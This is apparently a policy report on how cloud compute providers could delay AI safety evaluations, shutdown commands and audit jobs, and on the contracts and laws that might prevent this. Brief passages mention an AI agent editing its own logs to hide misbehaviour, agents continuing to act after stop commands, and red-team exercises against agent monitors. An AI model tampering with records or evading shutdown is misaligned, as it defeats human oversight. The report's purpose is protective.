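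| Provider's signed receipt | The provider had the request by a certain time | Whether the job ran, and why it was late |
| Repeatable test package | A reviewer can get the same result now | When the first test ran, and whether the developer left out other results |

If a log records the start of a test but not its end, the reviewer can't tell from the log alone whether the test crashed, somebody stopped it, or it finished on a machine that had lost its connection. Numbered entries at least show how many are missing, and an automatic entry every minute shows when the gap began. The reviewer can then look for other traces, such as bills or the timing messages that the job sent to an outside server. If there are none, the safest course is to treat the evaluation as unfinished and run it again.

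Keeping copies of the records elsewhere also protects them from the model. An agent that can edit the log on its own machine threatens the audit as much as a provider that deletes the log. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and said developers should treat monitoring tools as security-critical.

### Outside evaluators in 2026

Some of the people who might use these records now work inside the developer. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged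 information or the models' architecture.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

METR has also worked inside companies for shorter periods. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. In October it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

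In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

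Anthropic gives information about its compute as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. If a provider ever delayed safety work, METR staff might learn that tests had been delayed for lack of machines but be unable to publish the details. METR could still disclose that a redaction affected its findings.

Anthropic says evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). An evaluator could meet that condition and still rely on the same compute provider as the developer. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it acknowledges in *Featured Research* that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units in which developers measure model use.

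When METR tests a model through access that Anthropic supplies, the model must run on machines that Anthropic owns or rents. Neither organisation appears to have said whose machines they are. Since Anthropic runs its capacity as a single shared pool, a provider that slowed Anthropic's own evaluations could probably slow METR's too. Running Claude on machines that METR controls would avoid this but would normally reveal the model's architecture, which METR isn't allowed to see.

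Much of METR's work needs little computing power. The evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May 2026, included an unredacted version of Anthropic's report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A compute provider could do little to delay such a review unless the documents and messages depended on its systems.

Using more outside evaluators also gives more people access to confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts the organization's information into six levels of confidentiality. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and, in a separate incident, probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Giving evaluators their own copy of the weights would therefore carry the same kind of risk as giving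 one to a second provider. It would be easier to let evaluators start tests on the developer's standby machines and keep their own copy of the log.

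## What contracts permit and what past cut-offs show

A developer with no standby machines has to rely on its contract when a compute provider delays its work. Small customers accept the provider's standard terms, which are published online. Large developers negotiate their own contracts, most of which are unpublished. The public details of Anthropic's contracts mostly concern price, length and cancellation, not how quickly a supplier has to start a job.

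### Standard cloud terms

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft contracts all include a suspension right, which lets the provider stop service before the contract ends. The terms described here were in force in 2025, and all three companies sometimes revise them.

AWS can suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice, either for any breach of the agreement or if it determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could harm other customers, could be unlawful or could expose AWS to liability. Google normally gives a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy, but it can suspend service immediately if it reasonably believes that the customer's activity could harm its network or other customers, or if it suspects that an intruder is using the account. Microsoft promises notice unless it reasonably believes it has to act at once, and it suspends only the part of the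 service where that is necessary.

A test of a model's hacking ability could give a provider grounds for any of these suspensions, because it may look like a real attack from outside. AWS lets customers attack their own machines on listed services without asking first, but requires approval for some simulations. A developer should get written approval for hacking tests weeks before it needs to run them.

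A provider can usually delay a job without suspending the customer. It doesn't promise ordinary customers that machines will be available when they ask, and it decides how quickly to raise a quota and when to do maintenance. Google's virtual machines with AI chips generally have to stop during maintenance on the host computer, and customers often get about an hour's warning. Customers who rent spare machines at a discount agree that the provider can take them back almost immediately.

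| Standard term | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to end the contract without a reason | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days, but existing subscriptions run to their end |
| Warning before taking back discounted machines | 2 minutes | About 30 seconds | About 30 seconds |
| Monthly uptime promised for a single machine | 99.5% | 99.9% for most types | 99.9% with the faster disks |
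| Usual limit on damages | 12 months' fees for the affected service | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees for the affected service |

A provider could therefore leave an evaluation in a queue overnight, or take two days to approve a quota request, without breaching any express term. The developer might still have a claim, because American courts generally read a duty of good faith into contracts, and a provider that used its discretion over quotas to hurt a competitor might breach that duty. But the developer would have to show the provider's motive, and the provider holds most of the records that could serve as evidence.

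Even a successful claim may bring in little money. Suppose a developer pays $10 million a year for a service and loses $50 million because a delay holds up a release. Damages would be capped at $10 million, and the developer would probably get much less because standard terms also exclude lost profits.

### Why uptime promises miss the problem

A service-level agreement is a contract's promise of a measured level of service, usually backed by credits on the bill. A common promise for a single rented machine is 99.9% uptime. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the provider can keep that promise with

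43,200 × 0.1% ≈ 43 minutes

of failure. All 43 minutes can come at once. If a developer has to stop an agent within ten minutes, one permitted failure could last more than four times as long as it can afford. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 258 more actions in that time.

An uptime promise of 99.99% would allow only about four minutes of downtime a month, but it would not limit delays to shutdown commands or evaluations. Under AWS's agreement for rented machines, a machine counts as unavailable when it has no connection to the outside. A machine that keeps running for half an hour after a stop command, while its agent sends emails, therefore has perfect uptime. A six-hour wait for machines to run an evaluation doesn't reduce uptime either, because the customer doesn't have those machines yet.

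The size of a credit doesn't depend on the harm an outage causes. Renting 64 processors at a hypothetical $3 an hour each costs $138,240 for 30 days. If an outage cut uptime to just below 99.9%, a typical credit of 10% would be worth $13,824, whether the outage interrupted nothing important or left a dangerous agent running. The customer usually has to claim the credit, and all three companies make credits the only remedy for missing the uptime target. AWS gives no credits for time when it has suspended the customer.

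The provider should promise to carry out every stop command within a fixed number of minutes, and compensate the developer for each one it carries out late. Even an average over commands could hide a serious failure, because if a developer sends 20 stop commands in a month and one fails completely, the success rate is still 95%.

### The SpaceX–Anthropic agreements

The public knows more about SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic than about most negotiated compute contracts, because both companies went public in 2026 and had to describe their business to investors. SpaceX now rents out AI chips much as specialist AI clouds do. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the two companies' filings, SpaceX's third-quarter report describes its cloud contracts as typically lasting three years, with either party free to leave on 90 days' notice.

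The terms changed several times. In SpaceX's first public prospectus, in May, the price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The passage, quoted in Willison (2026), mentioned no initial period. In the amended prospectus (*S-1/A*), either side could give notice only after the first three months, and the final prospectus of 12 June had the same wording. By October, Anthropic's registration statement put the cost of the agreements at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, and neither side could give notice until 2027.

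| Public description | When either side can first give notice | Earliest end of service |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's first prospectus, May 2026 | No initial period stated | 90 days after notice |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, June 2026 | About August 2026 | About early November 2026 |
| Anthropic's filing, October 2026, first agreement | January 2027 | Between early and late April 2027 |
| Anthropic's filing, October 2026, second agreement | March 2027 | Between late May and late June 2027 |

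The last two rows are ranges because the filing gives only the months in which the initial periods end. Cape Fear Advisors seems to have counted 90 days from the start of each month, while Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) seems to have counted from the end. Anthropic's amendment of 10 November did not change these terms.

On 28 May, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the deal a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, CNA reported. Three months plus 90 days' notice is also about 180 days, so he may have meant the deal's minimum length. He said that SpaceX had asked for the short term, would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", and might need the capacity back if computing power became very scarce. On 1 June he wrote that the deal might be renewed at a higher or lower price, or end, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says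 Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

Musk's remark about needing the capacity back matched what SpaceX was telling investors and regulators. In the S-1/A, SpaceX wrote that the arrangement still let it move the capacity to its own projects. When the US securities regulator asked why SpaceX hadn't published the agreements in full, SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that the company didn't depend on the agreements, partly because it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models, as Cape Fear Advisors recounts.

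In July, people speculated that SpaceX would end the lease after it released Grok 4.5, a competitor to Anthropic's models. Musk replied on X that he would never cut off Anthropic's access "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’*. He added that SpaceX launches satellites for its competitors on fair terms. The promise is some evidence of his intentions that month, but it would be hard to enforce because it doesn't define serious harm and no report suggests that the companies added it to their contracts.

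### The reported right to reclaim capacity

Some reports say SpaceX has a right to take its computers back from Anthropic, based on a post by Musk. Shortly after the deal became public on 6 May, he wrote on X that SpaceX reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did things that harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, copied the post the next day and presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm. The condition wasn't in the companies' press release, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract contained it. Euronews (2026) still had no confirmation on 11 May.

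No publicly reported term from either company's filings confirms the right Musk claimed. SpaceX's summary of the agreements in the S-1/A covers price, length, notice and who owns the customer's data, and has no condition about harm. The reported passages of Anthropic's October filing describe only the initial periods and the 90 days' notice. The right could still exist in the unpublished text.

If the right exists and takes effect immediately, SpaceX could switch off Anthropic's machines during the initial periods, possibly over a disputed incident that Anthropic was trying to investigate on those same machines. Without that right, Anthropic should have at least 90 days' warning, setting aside any ordinary suspension rights the contracts may also contain.

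Ninety days is long enough to finish any evaluation under way and copy the model elsewhere, but it may not be long enough to replace the capacity, which Anthropic usually books at least a year ahead. On SpaceX's October earnings call, Musk said the company had looked for outside machines to run its models, from the newest Nvidia chips to the old H100, and found none, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*.

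Notice can also be a bargaining tool. In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could use the exit clause to double or triple its price if data centres became scarcer. Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it* reported Musk's reply that the clause "works both ways", because Anthropic could leave if computing power became cheap. A developer whose provider has this leverage might hesitate to complain about slow evaluations just before a renewal.

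On 18 November, Musk said Anthropic had told him it was "extremely likely" to keep renting from SpaceX and would probably want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Anthropic has not announced such a deal. According to a meeting summary that circulated on X a week earlier, the SpaceX contract would end by the middle of 2027, but neither company confirmed this. As of 17 November, Infobae knew of no cancellation notice.

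Anthropic's other large contracts are harder to leave, which protects the suppliers' income at least as much as Anthropic's access to compute. Its commitments to Microsoft, Google and Amazon end early only if the supplier fails to fix a material breach, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on the confidential September draft. A few late evaluations would probably not be a material breach of a contract worth tens of billions of dollars, so Anthropic would have to keep paying a supplier it no longer trusted.

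### Three past cut-offs

Cloud companies have cut off customers before, on purpose and by accident. The three best-known cases give some idea of how much warning a customer gets and what ends the interruption. But none of them was a selective delay of AI safety work, and all three were immediately obvious to the customer.

Parler was a social network popular with American conservatives. On 9 January 2021, three days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account at the end of the next day. AWS said it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued on 11 January and argued, among other things, that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach.

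On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore Parler's service. The contract had a 30-day term, but AWS could suspend the service for any breach. The next term let AWS end the agreement immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. Parler came back on another company's servers in mid-February, about five weeks after it went down.

Google Cloud mistakenly cut off UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. When Google's staff set up the fund's private cloud in 2023, they left one setting blank in an internal tool. According to Google's account of May 2024, the software then gave the private cloud a one-year term and deleted it when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning because Google's software sends warnings when a customer requests a deletion, and UniSuper had not requested this one.

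UniSuper's members couldn't log in for about a week. Its engineers rebuilt the system with the help of backups in Google's separate storage service and at another company. A developer whose only copy of an unreleased model was in the deleted system couldn't have restored it.

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, lost its Microsoft email and other services on 22 July 2025, four days after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara said Microsoft had acted abruptly and on its own initiative, and had cut it off from its own data even though it had paid for its licences in full. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court ruled.

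| Case | Warning | Length of interruption | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS and Parler, 2021 | A little over a day | About five weeks | Parler found another host |
| Google Cloud and UniSuper, 2024 | None | About a week before members could log in | Staff rebuilt the system from backups |
| Microsoft and Nayara, 2025 | None, by Nayara's account | About eight days | Microsoft restored service after Nayara sued |

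Three well-known cases suggest that a customer should plan for a cut-off that comes with a day's warning or less and lasts a week or more. They are not a fair sample, since short interruptions and quiet settlements seldom make the news. Two of the three customers recovered using copies or machines outside the affected service, and no court ordered a provider to restore anything.

### How fast a court can act

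A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order, which briefly requires or forbids an action, on the day a customer requests it. In an extreme emergency, the judge can issue the order before hearing the other side, and it then lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. Parler waited ten days for a ruling. Microsoft restored Nayara's services within days without a ruling, though Nayara's suit may have helped persuade it.

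Arbitration, in which the parties agree to have a private judge settle their disputes, isn't necessarily faster. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, which runs a major arbitration court, an emergency arbitrator normally has 15 days from receiving the file to make an order.

A court could therefore help with an evaluation due in a month, and perhaps with an audit where the main danger is that the provider will delete records. It couldn't act in time to help if an agent had to be shut down within ten minutes.

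A developer can also get a court order faster if it has less to prove. Before ordering a provider to act, a judge will want to know whether the developer is likely to win its case. Parler was unlikely to win against AWS because AWS's standard terms allowed what AWS had done. If a contract required the provider to start a named class of jobs within two hours, the developer could show the judge that term and evidence that the job hadn't started in time, without having to prove why.

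### What a protective agreement would contain

A developer with enough bargaining power could ask for terms like the following. The numbers are illustrative.

1. *Protected jobs.* Safety evaluations, shutdown commands and audit jobs are protected. Evaluations and audits may together use up to 1,000 processors at once.
2. *Maximum queue time.* The provider starts every protected evaluation or audit within two hours of the request and carries out every shutdown command within two minutes. It doesn't take back the machines or schedule maintenance on them until the job ends.
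3. *Notice before suspension.* The provider gives 72 hours' written notice, with reasons, before it suspends protected jobs. It may act sooner against an immediate threat, but only on the machines involved. It never blocks a shutdown command.
4. *Emergency contact.* An engineer answers a dedicated telephone line at any hour. Within five minutes of a verified call, the engineer stops the developer's machines or disconnects them from the network.
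5. *Access to logs.* The provider keeps records of queue positions, priority changes, quota decisions and maintenance for a year, and hands over those for the developer's jobs within 24 hours of a request.
6. *Service during disputes.* If the parties disagree about a bill or an alleged breach, the provider keeps protected jobs running for 60 days and the developer keeps paying for them.
7. *Agreed damages.* The provider pays $50,000 for each hour by which a protected evaluation or audit starts late, and $50,000 for each late shutdown command, up to $5 million a year. The developer doesn't have to prove its loss.

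The second and fourth clauses work together. If a stop command fails after two minutes and staff telephone the provider at once, the provider has to cut off the machines by the seventh minute. If the agent has to stop within ten minutes, that leaves three to spare. The provider needs to verify the call, perhaps with codes held by two people at the developer. Otherwise, anyone who learned the number could shut down the developer's business.

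The ban on blocking shutdown commands covers the case where a suspension locks a developer's staff out of their account before the machines have stopped, which could leave a model running with nobody able to reach it. The provider should have to stop the machines before locking staff out, or keep the stop command available.

Under the seventh clause, an evaluation that started 24 hours late would cost the provider $1.2 million. That should make an engineer hesitate to give the job low priority, but it may not deter a competitor that expects to gain more from delaying a release. A court might reject a much larger sum, because American courts generally refuse to enforce agreed damages that are out of proportion to any loss the parties could have expected. The contract should therefore record how the parties calculated the figure, for example from the cost of idle staff and replacement machines.

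Large customers sometimes get remedies for missed deadlines. Google, which also rents capacity from SpaceX, may end its agreement or take fewer chips at a lower fee if SpaceX misses a September delivery, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. That term covers deliveries of whole blocks of chips rather than single jobs. But if a supplier will accept a penalty for delivering thousands of chips late, it isn't unreasonable to ask for one for starting an evaluation late.

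### What a provider would object to

A provider's most obvious worry is that customers would label ordinary work as safety work to get priority. The limit of 1,000 processors addresses most of this worry. A developer could get priority on at most 1,000 processors, which is 1% of the total for a customer that rents 100,000, and filling that allowance with routine training would leave nothing for a real evaluation. The allowance is still large enough to finish a 5,000 processor-hour evaluation in five hours. An outside reviewer could also check a random sample of protected jobs after they finish, and the developer could lose its priority for a month if the reviewer found ordinary work among them.

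Shutdown commands shouldn't count towards the limit, because a customer gains nothing by stopping its own models for no reason.

The developer also worries about labels, because labelling a job as protected lets the provider identify exactly which work to delay. The developer can avoid this by permanently reserving the 1,000 processors and running its own scheduler on them. The provider then has to keep them working without knowing what they are running. The queue limit would matter only when the developer needed machines beyond those it had reserved.

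Reserving that many processors costs $26 million a year at $3 an hour each, and the developer would have to pay most of it. The provider could reduce the price by renting idle reserved machines to other customers on condition that it can take them back within two minutes, but it would then know each time the developer asked for them.

Providers will also say that they can't promise to avoid hardware failures and power cuts. The contract could excuse a delay if the provider produces records showing that the same fault held up other customers' comparable jobs for about as long. This puts the burden of proof on the company that has the evidence, so a provider that deleted its logs or was slow to produce them would have to pay.

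Security is the hardest objection to answer. If a model escapes from a hacking evaluation and starts attacking the provider's other customers, the provider can't wait 72 hours to stop it, and the developer shouldn't want it to. But any emergency exception also gives the provider an excuse to stop an evaluation it dislikes. The contract can reduce misuse of the exception by requiring written reasons within an hour, limiting the interruption to the machines involved, and letting an independent engineer decide within a day whether the job can resume, but it can't prevent misuse entirely. It also can't make a provider keep serving a customer when sanctions or a government order forbid it.

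A provider with more demand than capacity may refuse such clauses. Musk said in October that SpaceX could rent out its capacity "several times over", Asianet Newsable reported, and a small developer has little to offer a supplier in that position. The easiest clauses for a provider to grant are the emergency contact, the access to logs and the rule that a suspension never blocks a shutdown command, because none of them requires it to reserve processors.

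## What the law requires of compute providers

If a developer can't get protective terms into its contract, the law mostly doesn't supply them. AI laws in Europe and the United States require developers to test their models and report accidents, while the laws that bind cloud companies deal with other matters, such as letting customers leave or keeping banks running. No AI law now in force appears to oblige a compute provider to start an evaluation, carry out a shutdown command or run an audit job by a set time.

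### European rules

The EU AI Act uses the word "provider" for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, so its duties fall on Anthropic or OpenAI, not on whoever owns the computers they use. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that rents a data centre doesn't own that infrastructure, so it can meet the last duty only through its contract with the owner.

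A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer that follows the code sends a first report within 2 days if its model may have caused serious disruption to critical infrastructure, within 5 days for a serious security breach, within 10 days for a death and within 15 days for serious harm to health.

The European Commission can also run its own tests on a model and demand access to it. A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a compute provider delayed the test, the developer would presumably argue that it wasn't negligent, and would need records to prove it.

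Under one clause of the AI Act, a company that supplies tools or services for a "high-risk" system, such as software that sorts job applicants, must agree in writing with the system's developer on the technical access and help the supplier will give. Lawyers could argue over whether computing power alone counts as such a service. The clause doesn't apply yet, and it leaves the contract to set how quickly the supplier must help.

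The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, binds compute providers directly when their customers are in the EU. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible, and must keep the service running meanwhile. Leaving can therefore take about three months, or nine at worst. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for switching.

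These rules help a developer leave a provider it distrusts, but they work far too slowly to help when an evaluation is delayed. They also don't require the provider to treat all customers' jobs equally. Services built mostly to one customer's specification are exempt from some of the rules, including the ban on switching charges. This exemption may cover the giant clusters that leading developers lease.

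The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closest to the terms a developer would want, but it protects banks, insurers and other financial firms. Since January 2025, a financial firm's contract with a technology supplier for an important function has had to include measurable performance targets, audit rights, and an exit period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. The supplier must also help when its service causes an incident. European supervisors oversee the suppliers the sector depends on most, and in November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

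An AI developer isn't a financial firm, so DORA gives it no rights against its compute provider. If a bank uses the developer's model for important work, the developer may have to accept DORA terms, which gives it a reason to pass them on to its compute provider. But the parties choose the performance targets, so a bank's contract might require a chatbot to answer within two seconds without setting a time limit for switching it off.

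### State laws, and a shutdown duty that failed

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. If a developer commits in its framework to running a test before release and its compute provider delays that test, the developer has to postpone the release or violate the framework.

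SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, with a report due by 1 January 2027. Such a cluster could provide standby capacity for evaluations, but the law doesn't fund it.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require compute providers to run safety jobs or treat customers equally. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes Illinois' SB 315 as closely related to both laws and gives no sign that it differs on compute providers' duties. The summary listed all three as state statutes in July 2026. Trahan, a Democrat, co-sponsors a federal bill that would override state rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports.

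An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, did cover compute providers. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. It applied to clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the number format. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the cluster's operator had to check the customer's identity and purpose, keep records for the state's attorney general, and be able to promptly shut down all the machines running that customer's models.

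The final version of the bill required operators to have this ability but didn't say when they had to use it, so developers couldn't have relied on it to get a stop command obeyed and customers couldn't have known when to expect a shutdown. As first introduced, the bill would also have required operators to publish uniform prices and banned unlawful discrimination in price or access. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how dangerous their use was.

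### The FRONTIER Act

Two bills that reached the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would let the federal government order a shutdown. The broader one, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even before any harm occurs. This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without human oversight.

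A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days, according to Trahan's office. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The developer can ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. No court could halt a provisional order before a final order replaced it.

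A suspension order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who takes part in the suspended activity. A hosting company that kept a suspended model running might count as taking part, so it would probably have to stop. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations are crimes.

The Secretary can only order suspensions or restrictions, however, and cannot make a hosting company run a test. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it. If one condition were a new evaluation, a slow compute provider could prolong its customer's suspension, and a provider with a competing model might benefit from the delay.

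The bill's other duties also fall on developers. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must have an independent auditor check each year that they follow their safety frameworks. A developer must engage its first auditor within a year of the law's enactment or within 90 days of reaching those thresholds, whichever is later. The very largest developers must also retain a licensed verifier, who must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but an auditor could still depend on computers owned by the developer's competitor.

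### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to issue orders to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Homeland Security Secretary would also have to wait for a "covered incident", such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. The FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary of Commerce to wait for such an incident.

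A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the request fails. A company that asks at the last moment might therefore wait a week for an answer while its model stays off. The company also has 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no end date for an order.

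Companies would also have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's answers, cut off users and shut the model down. They would have to report a covered incident within 15 days. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for failing in these duties and $20 million a day for defying an order.

The bill applies these duties to a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. A company that only rents out machines probably falls outside this definition, because its customer operates the model. A cloud company that runs Claude in its own managed service might be covered, because it sells access to the model rather than just hosting it.

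No clause requires a compute provider to help a developer carry out an order. If a stop command were delayed in the provider's systems, the developer could be fined $20 million a day, although the Secretary would have to consider how much the developer was to blame and whether it had tried in good faith to comply.

The bill also counts "interference with" a lawful instruction to shut down a model as a covered incident, and doesn't limit this to interference by the model. A compute provider could therefore cause a covered incident by deliberately blocking a shutdown command. But the developer would have to report it and would receive any order that followed. The government could at least investigate the provider, since the bill lets the Secretary subpoena testimony and documents. A subpoena could produce the queue records and internal messages that a developer can't get by itself.

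The bill doesn't count incidents inside "red-teaming or other structured testing," which leaves out the evaluations most likely to endanger a host's other customers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) asks whether the bill would have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside an OpenAI test.

Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced. On 19 November Trahan outlined a new version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, but she had not published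 its text.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce both bills in the next Congress unless they pass before it begins. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues found it unclear what the Democrats' AI legislation would look like (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

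### The June 2026 export order

The US government has already interrupted access to two leading models without either bill. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which draws on the company's prospectus. After the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic restored access but warned investors that similar actions could follow.

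The government restricted the developer's models, and the developer switched them off. No compute provider caused this interruption, and it isn't a case of selective delay. Nothing in the prospectus, as Reuters describes it, suggests that safety evaluations stopped.

The episode still shows how far a legal restriction can spread. Export rules usually depend on who receives a technology and where, and a company that can't reliably sort its users may find it safer to cut off everyone. A compute provider that received an order about one model might likewise disconnect the customer's whole account, including evaluations, because it couldn't tell which jobs the order covered. An order to a provider should therefore name the machines or services that must stop, and exempt the tests the developer needs in order to show that the danger has passed.

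### Government orders that jump the queue

The government could also delay safety work by requiring compute providers to put other work first. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to perform contracts needed for national defence before all others. The Commerce Department calls these "rated orders". A company generally has to accept a rated order for something it normally supplies, and must reschedule other customers' work as needed to deliver on time. The Act covers services as well as goods, so computing time could probably qualify. These powers lapse unless Congress renews them from time to time.

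Suppose a provider has 10,000 processors free for a weekend, and a developer plans to use 1,000 of them for an evaluation that needs 5,000 processor-hours. A rated order then takes 9,500. If the evaluation gets the remaining 500, it takes ten hours instead of five. If the provider gives those 500 to another customer, the evaluation waits until Monday. The government requires the provider to put the rated order first, but the provider chooses which other customers to displace, so it could use a rated order as an excuse to delay a competitor. The Act also shields companies from damages for failures that result from obeying it, which could make a contract's penalty for late evaluations unenforceable.

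Officials could use the same power to put safety work first. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so they might place a rated order for a test of whether a model can attack power grids. American telephone law already has a priority system, the Telecommunications Service Priority programme. Hospitals, emergency services and others register their most important lines in advance, and telephone companies must install and repair those lines first. Nothing similar seems to exist for computing jobs.

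### Competition law

If a provider delayed a rival's evaluation to protect its own model, the rival might turn to competition law. But American courts seldom make a company help its competitors. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court considered a claim that Verizon, which owned the local telephone network in New York, had discriminated against competitors when filling their orders, to drive away their customers. The Court held that this was not a valid antitrust claim. Regulators had already made Verizon pay $13 million for its failures, under a separate telecommunications law that required it to share its network.

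A developer would have a better argument if its provider had served it promptly and profitably for years and then stopped. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Court ruled against a company that had ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival. The developer would still have to show that the provider had monopoly power or was dangerously close to getting it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about two-thirds of the cloud market (Ramzanali, 2025, *How to Regulate the Cloud*). That averages 22% each, well below what courts normally treat as a monopoly. The developer might argue that the relevant market is much narrower because it can't move a frontier model quickly, but it would have to prove this.

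EU law forbids a dominant company from treating equivalent customers differently in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage. Selective delay fits this description quite well, but the developer would again have to prove dominance, and a case in either system could take years.

### Treating the cloud like a utility

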